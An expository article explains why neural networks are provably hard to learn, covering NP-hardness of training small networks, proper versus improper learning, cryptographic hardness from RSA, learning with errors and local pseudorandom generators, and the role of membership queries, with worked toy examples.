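# Why neural networks are provably hard to learn, and why gradient descent works anyway

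## What does it mean for neural networks to be hard to learn?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function called its activation function. Training means choosing the weights so that the network's outputs fit a set of examples, such as photographs labelled with what they show. Since the 1980s computer scientists have studied how much computation this takes. They have proved that even small networks can compute functions that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples, provided that some widely trusted cryptographic assumptions hold. Yet engineers train networks with billions of weights by a simple procedure, gradient descent, and those networks recognise speech, translate and write programs. How these theorems fit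 with practice depends a good deal on what "hard to learn" means, and the phrase has had several meanings.

Many of the theorems concern networks with a single hidden layer, that is, one layer of neurons between input and output. With the ReLU activation, σ(t) = max(0, t), such a network with k hidden neurons computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ)

where x is a vector of n numbers, each wᵢ is a vector of n weights, and the aᵢ and bᵢ are single numbers. A deeper network feeds the outputs of one hidden layer into the next. Some papers count the output as a layer too, and write "depth 2" for a network with one hidden layer.

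The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from small random weights and draws a batch of examples. On that batch it computes the gradient of the loss L, a measure of how far the outputs are from the labels, and it moves all the weights a small step downhill:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The engineer chooses the step size η. If the loss were a convex, bowl-shaped function of the weights, SGD would provably get close to the minimum. With hidden neurons the loss is not convex, and no such general guarantee exists.

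### Three costs

Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *On the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning*, separates three considerations in choosing a class of predictors: expressiveness, or whether any network in the class computes the right function; sample complexity, or how many examples it takes to identify that network; and computational complexity, or how long it takes to find the network given enough examples. This division is still standard, though the names vary. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, starts from approximation, generalization and optimization.

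Limited expressiveness is not what makes neural networks hard to learn. One hidden layer of threshold neurons, which output one of two values according to whether their weighted sum exceeds a threshold, can compute any function from n bits to one bit, because each input pattern with a positive label can have its own neuron. That may take 2ⁿ neurons, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove in *Understanding Machine Learning* that an architecture must have exponential size to represent all such functions. But we don't need all of them, and any function that a computer can evaluate in T steps has a network of size of order T². Roughly, each layer holds the contents of the computer's memory at one step, and the connections to the next layer carry out one operation.

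The number of examples needed is manageable too. If a network has a thousand weights, each stored in 16 bits, there are at most 2^16,000 possible networks. Suppose that one of them labels every input correctly, and call a network bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad network fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The chance that any bad network fits all m examples is therefore at most 2^16,000 · e^(−εm). For ε = 1%, this becomes negligible at a little over 1.1 million examples, so a network that fits that many almost certainly errs on at most 1% of inputs. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible networks. For threshold networks with weights of unlimited precision, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David obtain a similar bound, of order E log E for a network with E connections.

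The remaining difficulty is the search. Trying all 2^16,000 networks in turn would take a number of steps with more than 4,800 digits. This does not rule out a fast method, which would be very valuable. On the other two counts, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write that polynomial-size networks seem to be the "ultimate learning paradigm", but they caution that training them is computationally hard.

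### What counts as learning

The standard definition comes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. A learner receives random examples (x, f(x)), where x comes from an unknown distribution D and f is an unknown member of a known class. The learner PAC-learns ("probably approximately correct") the class if, for every f in the class and any ε and δ, with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs a predictor that errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from D. An efficient learner does this in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of f.

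Theorists use several variants of this definition, and a hardness theorem is stronger if it rules out learning under an easier variant. One difference between variants is what the learner may output. A proper learner must output a member of the class that contains f, while an improper learner may output any predictor that a computer can evaluate efficiently. Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, describe a user who wants to predict a rule that happens to be a Boolean formula, and who would be just as happy with a Pascal program that predicts it.

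Definitions of learning also differ in how much accuracy they require. A weak learner only has to do slightly better than a coin toss, with error at most 1/2 − 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. In the distribution-free setting, a technique called boosting turns any weak learner into an accurate one. No such general conversion exists for a fixed distribution, so showing that weak learning is hard there is a stronger result than showing that accurate learning is hard.

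The difficulty of learning also depends on the labels. In noise-free learning, every label is exactly f(x). With noisy labels, some are wrong or no function in the class fits them all, so the learner has to come close to the best available fit. Noise changes the number of examples needed only a little, but it can make the computation much harder. For a single threshold neuron, if some setting of the weights fits all the labels, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. If none does, finding the setting that gets the fewest labels wrong is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem.

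Finally, a distribution-free learner must succeed for every distribution D, while a distribution-specific one may assume, for example, that inputs are Gaussian. Distribution-free hardness means only that some hard distribution exists, and that distribution may be contrived. Pitt and Valiant noted this about their own proofs.

### Three neurons and a puzzle about sets

Blum and Rivest proved one of the oldest and best-known hardness theorems for neural networks in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988). Their network has n binary inputs and three threshold neurons, two hidden and one output. They proved that deciding whether any weights reproduce every label in a given list of examples is NP-complete, which makes finding such weights NP-hard.

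Each of the two hidden neurons divides the input space with a plane. Suppose the output neuron computes AND, so every positive example must lie on the positive side of both planes, and no negative example may. Blum and Rivest used training examples to encode set splitting, a known NP-complete problem. The problem is to divide a set into two parts so that neither part contains a whole subset from a given list. Each element i becomes a negative example, with a 1 at position i and 0s elsewhere. Each listed subset becomes a positive example, with 1s at the positions of its elements. The all-zero input is also a positive example.

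If two suitable planes exist, each negative point lies beyond at least one of them, so we can split the elements into two parts by assigning each to a plane that its point lies beyond. If one part contained a whole listed subset, a single plane would cut off every element of that subset from the origin, so each of their points would satisfy a·x < −t, with t > 0. Adding up these inequalities gives a·x < −t for the subset's own point as well. But that point is positive and has to lie on the origin's side, so neither part can contain a whole listed subset, and the split solves the puzzle.

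Conversely, every valid split yields two planes. For the set {1, 2, 3} and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the split into {2} and {1, 3} is valid. The plane 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ = −½ separates the point 010 from the positive points 000, 110 and 011, and the plane −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ = −½ separates 100 and 001 from the same positive points. Six more points in three extra dimensions rule out the other functions that the output neuron could compute.

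Training remains hard in several related settings. Stephen Judd had already shown in 1987 that, for larger and more irregular networks, the problem stays NP-complete even if the network only has to get two thirds of the examples right. DasGupta (1995) extended the three-neuron result to a continuous, piecewise-linear activation, but observed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of inputs is constant.

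Training a network exactly with real-valued weights, even with one hidden layer, is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a real solution, which most theorists believe to be harder than NP. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) shows that when weights are limited to polynomially many bits, training deep ReLU networks is NP-complete, whereas training with polynomial activations is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2023) had already given polynomial-time algorithms for constant-size ReLU networks in which each hidden neuron feeds only one other. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, 2026) proves that finding the fewest hidden neurons for a given target function is NP-hard. All these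 results concern fitting a given dataset or a fully specified function. *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (Doron-Arad, 2024) states this limit explicitly, and also notes that a network with real-valued weights and more hidden neurons than examples can always fit its data.

### Fitting is not predicting

For proper learners, the NP-hardness of fitting does carry over to learning. Pitt and Valiant take a list of m examples, let D be the uniform distribution over that list, and run the learner with an error bound below 1/m, which allows no mistakes on the list. If some member of the class fits the examples, the learner very probably returns one, and if none does, the learner cannot succeed. The outcome therefore settles the NP-hard question of whether a fit exists in randomised polynomial time.

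The last step of this argument fails for an improper learner, which may return a predictor that fits every example even when no three-neuron network does. In that case, we can't infer anything about the sets from its success.

Pitt and Valiant's paper also contains the standard example of how much this can matter. A three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) is an OR of three terms, each of which is an AND of input bits or their negations, for instance

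(x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₃ AND x₄) OR x₅

Learning such formulas properly is hard because the examples can encode the problem of colouring a graph's vertices with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Juba and Lu (2015) explain the construction in *Lecture 5*. Each vertex i gives a positive example with a 0 at position i and 1s elsewhere. Each edge gives a negative example with 0s at its two ends and 1s elsewhere. A valid colouring gives a formula that fits these examples. Its red term is the AND of all xᵢ whose vertices are not red, and the blue and green terms follow the same rule. A red vertex's example satisfies the red term because its only 0 is at a bit that the term omits. An edge's example satisfies no term because its ends have different colours and no term omits both. Conversely, any three-term DNF that fits the data yields a valid colouring. Pitt and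 Valiant show that for k ≥ 4, k-term DNFs remain hard to learn even if the learner may use 2k − 3 terms.

Now let the learner answer in another form. By the distributive law, the formula above equals

(x₁ OR NOT x₃ OR x₅) AND (x₁ OR x₄ OR x₅) AND (x₂ OR NOT x₃ OR x₅) AND (x₂ OR x₄ OR x₅)

Every three-term DNF can be rewritten in this way as a 3-CNF, an AND of clauses with at most three literals each (a literal is a bit or its negation). There are only (2n)³ ways to pick three literals in order, so the learner can begin with the AND of all possible clauses and strike out each clause that some positive example violates. The true clauses are never struck out, so the result never accepts a negative example, and it accepts every positive example in the sample. The procedure runs in polynomial time, but the bound on the number of examples rises from order n/ε to order n³/ε.

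For any graph, the AND of the clauses (xᵢ OR xⱼ) over all its edges fits every example in the colouring data. A vertex's example has a single 0 and so satisfies every clause, while an edge's example violates the clause of that edge. The 3-CNF learner therefore succeeds whether or not the graph has a three-colouring, so the difficulty came entirely from the required form of the answer.

Blum and Rivest noticed a similar way around their own theorem. If the output neuron of their network computes XOR instead, training is still NP-complete, at least when inputs may take three values. But the label now depends only on the sign of the product (w₁·x + b₁)(w₂·x + b₂). Multiplying this out gives a linear function of the inputs and their pairwise products, which are about n² features. For binary inputs, a single threshold neuron on those features can fit any data that the XOR network can, and linear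 programming finds its weights.

Nobody had found a similarly easy solution for the AND version, or proved that none exists. The function is an intersection of two halfspaces, where a halfspace is everything on one side of a plane. *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (2025) calls it a central open question whether such functions can be learned efficiently under every input distribution. Alman (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, gives the first improvement on exponential time, an algorithm that learns any function of k halfspaces in about 2^(√n·(log n)^O(k)) steps. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) shows that the running time can grow far more slowly with k if inputs keep a minimum distance from the planes. So the complexity of predicting this network's output was still unknown decades after Blum and Rivest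 determined the complexity of fitting it.

Training in practice is usually improper. An engineer does not know the smallest network that would work, usually trains a much larger one, and cares about its predictions rather than its form. A hardness theorem relevant to this practice must cover improper learners, which the reduction from fitting cannot do. A theorem that covers every efficient algorithm also needs an unproved assumption because, as Pitt and Valiant observe, most reasonable classes would be learnable if P equalled NP. Theorists have mostly taken this assumption from cryptography, though they can do without one for learners that use only averages over the data. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2024) proves that if certain standard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in high dimension) are hard in the worst case, then no polynomial-time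 learner, proper or improper, can even weakly learn intersections of slightly more than log log n halfspaces in n dimensions.

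## How does a secret key make a function impossible to learn?

Cryptographers build functions that are easy to compute with a secret key and unpredictable without it. No efficient learner can learn an unpredictable function. Theorists can therefore use the assumption that a cipher is secure to prove that learning is hard even for improper learners, whose answers can take any form.

The simplest case is a family of pseudorandom functions f_s, one for each key s, that a computer can evaluate quickly. An efficient observer who does not know the key cannot tell f_s from a truly random function, even by asking for its values at inputs they choose. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali constructed such families in the 1980s.

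Suppose that each f_s outputs one bit, and that some efficient learner predicts f_s on fresh random inputs with probability 1/2 + 1/p(n), for a polynomial p. We can use this learner to test whether a box contains f_s or a truly random function. We train the learner on examples from the box, then pick a new random input x and compare its prediction with the box's answer. If the box contains f_s, they agree with probability 1/2 + 1/p(n). If it contains a random function, they agree about half the time, because the answer at x is independent of the learner's examples unless x was among them, which is very unlikely with 2ⁿ possible inputs. Cryptographers count any gap of one over a polynomial as distinguishing the two, so f_s is not pseudorandom. The argument also covers a learner that chooses its own inputs. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota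 and colleagues, 2022) traces the argument to Valiant's 1984 paper on PAC learning.

Pseudorandom functions show that some functions with small circuits are unlearnable, but they don't show that any particular simple class is unlearnable. The general construction only guarantees that the functions have polynomial-size circuits, and such circuits form a much larger class than small formulas or shallow networks.

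### The eavesdropper as a learner

Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), used public-key encryption to find much simpler unlearnable functions. In such a scheme, Alice publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, and keeps a private key for decrypting them. Suppose Eve, an eavesdropper, has intercepted the encryption of a single bit and has an efficient learner for a class of functions that contains Alice's decryption function.

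1. She picks a random bit and encrypts it with Alice's public key.
2. She writes down the ciphertext as an input and the bit as its label. Alice's decryption function would map this ciphertext to this bit, so the pair is a correctly labelled example of that function.
3. She repeats this until she has enough examples, and runs the learner on them.
4. She applies the resulting predictor to the ciphertext that she intercepted.

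The intercepted ciphertext comes from the same distribution as her examples, so the learner's guarantee covers it. Even a weak learner would give her the right bit noticeably more than half the time, which would break the scheme. So if the scheme is secure, no efficient learner exists for any class that contains its decryption functions. Kearns and Valiant point out that the problem is still fair, because a small function, decryption with Alice's private key, fits all the examples.

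A simpler decryption function gives a stronger result. Kearns and Valiant used RSA, in which the public key is an exponent e and a product N of two primes, and the ciphertext of x is xᵉ mod N. The private key is an exponent d that reverses the encryption. Eve's learner only has to predict the last bit of x, since earlier work had shown that doing this slightly better than chance is as hard as recovering all of x.

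Raising a number to the power d takes a long chain of multiplications, which a shallow circuit cannot carry out. Kearns and Valiant therefore included the repeated squares of the ciphertext in each example. Anyone can compute these squares from the ciphertext, so including them reveals nothing new, and decryption only has to multiply the squares that match the 1s in d's binary form. With N = 55, e = 3 and d = 27, for example, the message 7 is encrypted as 7³ = 343, which is 13 mod 55. The repeated squares of 13 mod 55 are 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, decryption computes 13 · 4 · 36 · 31, which is 7 mod 55, the original message.

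Threshold circuits with a constant number of layers can do this multiplication, and so can Boolean formulas of polynomial size. Kearns and Valiant concluded that no efficient algorithm can even weakly learn either class unless someone can invert RSA efficiently. They proved the same for finite automata, simple machines that read their input one symbol at a time. Threshold circuits are a kind of neural network, but these have several hidden layers. Extending the result to networks with a single hidden layer required a cipher with simpler decryption.

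### Learning with errors

That cipher rests on a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Fix a modulus p and a secret vector s of n integers mod p. Each example consists of a random vector a and the number

b = a·s + e mod p

where e is a small random error. The task is to recover s, or merely to tell such examples from pairs in which b is random. For a prime p of polynomial size, these two tasks are equally hard up to polynomial factors. If there were no errors, Gaussian elimination would recover s from little more than n examples. But elimination adds up many multiples of the equations, and the errors grow until they swamp the answer.

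Oded Regev introduced LWE in 2005, together with a public-key scheme based on it. The private key is s, and the public key is a list of LWE examples. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random subset of the list to get a pair (a, b), then adds p/2, rounded down, to b if the bit is 1. The recipient computes b − a·s mod p, which equals the sum of the errors, plus about p/2 if the bit is 1. The recipient decodes the bit as 0 if the result is closer to 0 than to p/2, and as 1 otherwise.

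Here is an instance far too small to be secure, with n = 2, p = 17 and private key s = (3, 5). The public key contains only the columns a and b.

| a | a·s mod 17 | Error | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 6 | +1 | 7 |
| (6, 2) | 11 | −1 | 10 |
| (9, 7) | 11 | +1 | 12 |
| (2, 11) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the sender picks (1, 4) and (9, 7) to encrypt a 0. Their sum is a = (10, 11), with b = 7 + 12 = 19, or 2 mod 17. Alice computes 2 − (3·10 + 5·11) = −83, which is 2 mod 17. This is closer to 0 than to 8, so she reads a 0. Now suppose the sender picks the same two rows and (2, 11) to encrypt a 1. Then a = (12, 5) mod 17 and b = 7 + 12 + 10 + 8 = 37, or 3 mod 17. Alice computes 3 − (3·12 + 5·5) = −58, which is 10 mod 17. This is closer to 8, so she reads a 1.

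*Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Klivans and Sherstov, 2009) uses the scheme with a prime p between n² and 2n² and a public key of 5(n + 1)(1 + 2 log n) pairs. For n = 100, the key has about 7,200 pairs, which have far too many subsets for Eve to try.

If the b's in the public key were truly random, a ciphertext would reveal almost nothing about the bit, because the sum of a random subset of so many random pairs is almost uniformly distributed. So anyone who can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 can tell LWE examples from random pairs. Regev proved that this would yield an efficient quantum algorithm that, for every lattice in n dimensions, could approximate the length of the shortest nonzero vector and find n short, linearly independent vectors. Because the algorithm would work even for the hardest lattices, this is an advantage over RSA, where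 the numbers people actually use might be easier to factor than the hardest ones.

### One hidden layer is enough

Decryption in Regev's scheme requires very little computation. In the toy instance, let

S = b − 3a₁ − 5a₂

without reducing mod 17. Since each entry of the ciphertext lies between 0 and 16, S is a whole number between −128 and 16. The decrypted bit is 0 if S lies in one of nine intervals, each running from 4 below a multiple of 17 to 3 above it, and 1 otherwise.

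A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute this directly. For the interval around 17k, put t = S − 17k and take

σ(t + 5) − σ(t + 4) − σ(t − 3) + σ(t − 4)

For whole numbers t, this equals 1 from −4 to 3 and 0 everywhere else. Subtracting the nine bumps from 1 gives the decrypted bit. The network has 37 hidden neurons, four for each interval and one for the constant. In the full-size scheme, the number of intervals grows only polynomially with n, so a one-hidden-layer network of polynomial size still decrypts correctly. Eve's argument shows that this network is hard to learn.

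Klivans and Sherstov proved hardness for a more restricted class, intersections of halfspaces. In their construction, one inequality excludes each interval on which the bit is 0. In the toy instance, the inequality for the interval around 17k is

(S − 17k + ½)² > 3.5²

and the bit is 1 exactly when all nine inequalities hold. They are quadratic, so they are not yet halfspaces. But if we multiply out the square, each becomes linear in the inputs and their pairwise products. Eve can compute these products herself and add them to every example before she runs the learner. A distribution-free learner has to cope with whatever distribution results. Blum and Rivest used the same change of variables to get around the hardness of their XOR network, whereas here it helps to prove hardness.

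The products are necessary because, for suitable ciphertexts, decryption computes the parity of a set of bits, and no intersection of polynomially many halfspaces can compute parity from the bits alone. Decryption can compute parity because (p − 1)/2 times the number of ones among the bits is close to 0 mod p when that number is even and close to p/2 when it is odd.

In the full-size scheme, Klivans and Sherstov write all the numbers in binary, which allows them to reduce each coefficient mod p. The range of S is then small enough that n log p inequalities suffice. They also pad the examples with inputs that are always zero. This raises the dimension without adding halfspaces, so the number of halfspaces can be an arbitrarily small fixed power of the dimension.

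Klivans and Sherstov's theorem covers intersections of n^ε halfspaces in n dimensions, for any constant ε > 0. It assumes that no efficient quantum algorithm solves both of Regev's lattice problems to within a factor of about n^1.5, because an efficient learner for these intersections, even a weak one, would yield such an algorithm. A version based on an earlier scheme of Regev's assumes instead that no efficient classical algorithm finds the shortest vector of a lattice when it is shorter than every non-parallel vector by a factor of about n^1.5. An AND of threshold neurons computes such an intersection, as in Blum and Rivest's network, so their hardness result also applies to threshold networks of polynomial size with one hidden layer.

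### Fewer halfspaces

Even if the lattice problems take exponential time, padding gives no hardness result below about log N halfspaces in N dimensions. Stefan Tiegel's *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* proves hardness for slightly more than log log N halfspaces by making better use of the extra dimensions. When N is a million, log N is about 20 and log log N is a little over 4, although these are growth rates and not bounds for any single N.

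Tiegel starts from continuous LWE, a relative of LWE with Gaussian inputs, rather than from the cryptosystem. The examples look Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one. Along that direction they lie in thin parallel slabs, alternately positive and negative, and about 2n slabs of each kind hold nearly all the probability. A quadratic inequality can exclude one negative slab. A polynomial of degree 2d can be negative on d separate slabs, so about 2n/d inequalities of that degree can exclude them all. To turn these inequalities into halfspaces, the learner must receive all products of up to 2d input coordinates, which raises the dimension N to about n^(2d).

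Let k be the number of halfspaces, so that d is about 2n/k. Any polynomial in N is then at most 2^(C(n log n)/k) for some constant C. If k grows faster than log n, this bound is eventually less than 2^(cn) for every constant c > 0. Since the learning problem is assumed to take exponential time in n, time polynomial in N is not enough to solve it. When k is only slightly larger than log n, log n is about the same as log log N.

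This result requires a stronger assumption than Klivans and Sherstov's. They assume that the lattice problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, while Tiegel assumes that even quantum algorithms need time exponential in n. No faster algorithm is known, and finding one would be a major breakthrough. Under the weaker assumption that the problems take time about 2^(n^(1−δ)), the proof still rules out efficient learning for slightly more than (log N)^δ halfspaces.

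The method cannot prove hardness for a constant number of halfspaces, because linear programming learns these particular examples in time N^O(k). Daniely and Vardi, in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021), prove hardness for any number of halfspaces that grows with the dimension, however slowly. Their proof relies on the less established assumption that certain very simple functions can stretch a short random string into a longer random-looking one. For just two halfspaces, Tiegel knows of no evidence of hardness beyond a few structural observations.

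None of these theorems rules out an efficient learner that succeeds on all the data people care about. Their hard examples are ciphertexts, or slabs that serve the same purpose, designed to conceal their labels. Regev's ciphertexts look like lists of uniformly random numbers to anyone without the key, whereas photographs and sentences don't look random.

### Does it help to choose the inputs?

So far the learner has seen only random examples. A learner with membership queries can also ask for the target's value at any input it chooses. Kearns and Valiant proved that finite automata are hard to learn from random examples, but an algorithm by Dana Angluin learns them efficiently when it can also make queries.

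Queries also break Regev's scheme. In the toy instance, Eve could ask for the decryption of a = (1, 0) with every b from 0 to 16. The answer is 0 when b − s₁ lies between −4 and 3 mod 17, which here means b = 16 and b from 0 to 6. This run of zeros ends at s₁ + 3, so s₁ = 3. Another 17 queries with a = (0, 1) reveal s₂. Breaking the full-size scheme takes at most np such queries, a polynomial number. A public key only gives Eve ciphertexts that she made herself, so security against eavesdroppers does not imply security against a learner that can have arbitrary ciphertexts decrypted.

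Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn even when the learner can query the function on inputs of its choice, because their definition already allows such queries. In the 1990s, Michael Kharitonov used a related construction to show that constant-depth threshold circuits are also hard to learn with queries, even if the learner only has to predict well on uniformly random bits.

Carrying this over to ReLU networks takes some care. A ReLU network accepts any real numbers as inputs, so a learner could query it at fractional values, where its output might give away the key. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a construction that Daniely and Vardi had devised for random examples. Let f_s be a pseudorandom function on bits, written as a ReLU network with output between 0 and 1. The new network takes a real vector z and computes

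ReLU(f_s(N₁(z)) − N₂(z))

N₁ replaces each positive coordinate with 1 and each negative coordinate with 0, except in a narrow band near zero. There it climbs from 0 to 1, because a ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump. N₂ is zero when every coordinate is well away from this band, and at least 1 when any coordinate is inside it. Subtracting N₂ therefore brings the output down to zero wherever N₁ would give f_s a fractional input.

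As a result, the network's output at z depends only on N₂(z), which anyone can compute, and on the value of f_s at the bit pattern given by the signs of z. Someone who can query f_s only on bits can therefore answer any query about the new network. So an efficient query learner for such networks could also learn f_s efficiently from queries, which is impossible.

Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in cryptography, threshold circuits of depth four can compute pseudorandom functions. The construction adds two hidden layers, so ReLU networks with six hidden layers are hard to learn from queries. If we instead assume that LWE is hard, the same result holds for some larger constant number of layers. In both cases the learner fails even to get its average squared error on Gaussian inputs down to 1/16.

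The output of a network with one hidden layer, however, is piecewise linear, and its slope changes only where the input to some neuron passes through zero. A learner that can query the network can search along a line for such a kink and measure the gradient on either side. The two gradients differ by a multiple of that neuron's weight vector. In the 37-neuron network that decrypts the toy scheme, every such difference is a multiple of (−3, −5, 1), so a single kink reveals the private key.

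In a general network, kinks can lie very close together or nearly cancel, but in 2021 Chen, Klivans and Meka gave an efficient query algorithm for arbitrary ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In the same year, Daniely and Granot gave a polynomial-time algorithm that exactly extracts a ReLU network with two hidden layers. Such algorithms matter in practice because an attacker can use queries to copy a network that a company offers as a service.

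It is not clear how far queries help for networks between these shallow ones and those with six hidden layers. Chen and colleagues expect a full answer to be difficult, because it seems closely tied to a long-standing open question about how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function. Depth four is enough under widely believed assumptions, but they describe the question as open for threshold circuits of depth three.

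## How small and how ordinary can a hard network be?

In the hard networks built from ciphers, the number of neurons grows polynomially with the size of the cipher. A second line of proofs, based on random constraint problems, gives hard networks with far fewer neurons. Theorists have also used these proofs to test whether hard weights are rare.

### Nobody can learn coin tosses

*From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) introduced the method. An improper learner can output a function outside the class, so it can sometimes fit data that no function in the class fits. But no efficient learner can fit a long enough list of labels chosen by coin toss, whatever kind of function it outputs.

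This follows from a counting argument. A learner's predictor depends only on the examples it reads and its own random bits, so if these total M bits, the learner can return at most 2^M different predictors. Suppose it draws its examples from a list of m inputs with random labels. The probability that a fixed predictor errs on at most a quarter of the list is at most 2^(−m/8), so the probability that at least one of the 2^M predictors does this well is at most 2^(M − m/8). For M = 10,000 and m = 100,000, this bound is 2^(−2,500).

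If some function in the class fits the list, the learner is guaranteed a small error. We can therefore tell the two kinds of list apart by running the learner and measuring its error. So if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart, however large a polynomial we choose for the length of the list, the class is hard to learn even improperly.

Constraint problems provide lists of this kind. In K-SAT, each clause is an OR of K literals, and the task is to find an assignment of the variables that satisfies every clause. A random formula with many more clauses than variables almost certainly has no such assignment, but it may be hard to distinguish from a formula that has one. To turn this into a learning problem, we treat each clause as an input and the assignment as the unknown function, which labels a clause 1 if the assignment satisfies it and 0 if not.

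Daniely and colleagues assumed that this kind of problem is hard for a broad family of constraints, most of which nobody had studied. From this they concluded that DNF formulas are hard to learn if the number of terms grows at all with n. Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer then refuted the assumption with an efficient algorithm, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) recounts.

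In *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) needed only an assumption about K-SAT itself. They assume that for every power d, there is some K for which no efficient algorithm can tell random K-SAT formulas with n^d clauses from satisfiable ones. The best algorithms they knew of need about n^(K/2) clauses to do this. With slightly fewer clauses, a large family of standard solvers takes exponential time, because any refutation of the kind these solvers produce is exponentially long.

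A satisfiable formula gives a list in which every label is 1, so a predictor that always outputs 1 fits it perfectly. To prevent this, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz combine q clauses that share no variables into a bundle, and label a bundle 1 if the assignment satisfies all of its clauses. They then replace about half of the bundles with fresh random ones labelled 0. If the original formula was random, the labels are now coin tosses. If it was satisfiable, its satisfying assignment almost certainly fits the new examples too, because it very probably violates at least one clause in a random bundle. With K = 3 and q = 100, an assignment satisfies a whole random bundle with probability (7/8)^100, or less than two in a million.

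Since this has to work for polynomially many bundles at once, q must grow faster than log n. The rule "some clause in the bundle fails" is an OR of q ANDs, which is a DNF formula with q terms. Such formulas are therefore hard to learn, and so are intersections of q halfspaces and networks with one hidden layer of q neurons and an activation on the output. Even an error slightly below one half is hard to achieve, because boosting could turn a learner that achieved it into an accurate one.

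If the labels may be noisy, even a single neuron can be hard to learn. The same assumption implies that no efficient learner, proper or improper, can always come close to the accuracy of the best halfspace. In *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, Daniely (2015) also proved hardness for a single halfspace without the refuted assumption.

### Hiding a seed in a few neurons

Bundling forces the number of neurons above log n. Daniely and Vardi avoid bundling in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* by starting from a problem whose labels already look like coin tosses.

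They use a generator that Oded Goldreich proposed in 2000. Its secret seed is a string of n random bits. It also has a fixed rule P, which takes k bits and returns one, and m public lists, each naming k different positions in the seed, chosen at random. The i-th output bit is the result of applying P to the seed bits at the positions on the i-th list. The generator is local, meaning that k stays constant as n grows.

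Daniely and Vardi assume that for every power s there is a rule P such that no efficient algorithm, given the lists and a string of n^s bits, can tell the generator's output from random bits with an advantage of more than one third.

Here is a tiny generator with n = 4, k = 3 and seed 1001. Its rule is P(u, v, w) = u XOR (v AND w), and it stretches four bits to six.

| Positions on the list | Seed bits there | Output bit | Input vector for the learner |
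|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0111 1011 1110 |
| 2, 1, 4 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1011 0111 1110 |
| 3, 4, 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1101 1110 1011 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1011 1101 0111 |
| 4, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1110 0111 1101 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1101 0111 1011 |

In the last column, each list becomes an input vector, and the output bit becomes its label. The vector has one block of n bits for each position on the list, with a 0 at that position and 1s everywhere else. Anyone can write down these examples from the public lists and the output, without knowing the seed.

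A small network with the seed in its weights computes all the labels. The rule P returns 1 for four patterns of seed bits, 100, 101, 110 and 011, and the network has one hidden neuron for each. Take the neuron for 011. It should fire when the first position on the list holds a 0 in the seed and the other two hold a 1. Since the seed has 1s at positions 1 and 4, the 0 in the first block must not be at either of these. In the other two blocks, it must not be at position 2 or 3, where the seed has 0s. If we call the three blocks a, b and c, the neuron computes

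σ(a₁ + a₄ + b₂ + b₃ + c₂ + c₃ − 5)

This is 1 if all six bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 1 for the second row of the table, where all six bits are 1, and 0 for the third row, where c₂ is 0. The other three neurons work in the same way. The seed bits on a list can match only one pattern, so at most one neuron outputs 1, and the network's output is the sum of the four. In general the network needs at most 2^k hidden neurons, however long the seed is.

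Now suppose an efficient learner can learn one-hidden-layer networks with q(n) hidden neurons, where q grows with n, perhaps very slowly. We can use it to break the generator with the same kind of test as for pseudorandom functions. Given the lists and a string that may or may not be random, we label each input vector with the corresponding bit of the string, train the learner on some of these examples and measure its error on the others. We answer "generator" if the error is at most 20%, and "random" otherwise.

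If the string came from the generator, a network with at most 2^k neurons fits every example, so with probability at least 3/4 the learner errs on at most 10% of new inputs. If the string is random, the error is close to 50%. For large n, we can therefore use the error to identify the string's source correctly more than two thirds of the time in both cases, which contradicts the assumption.

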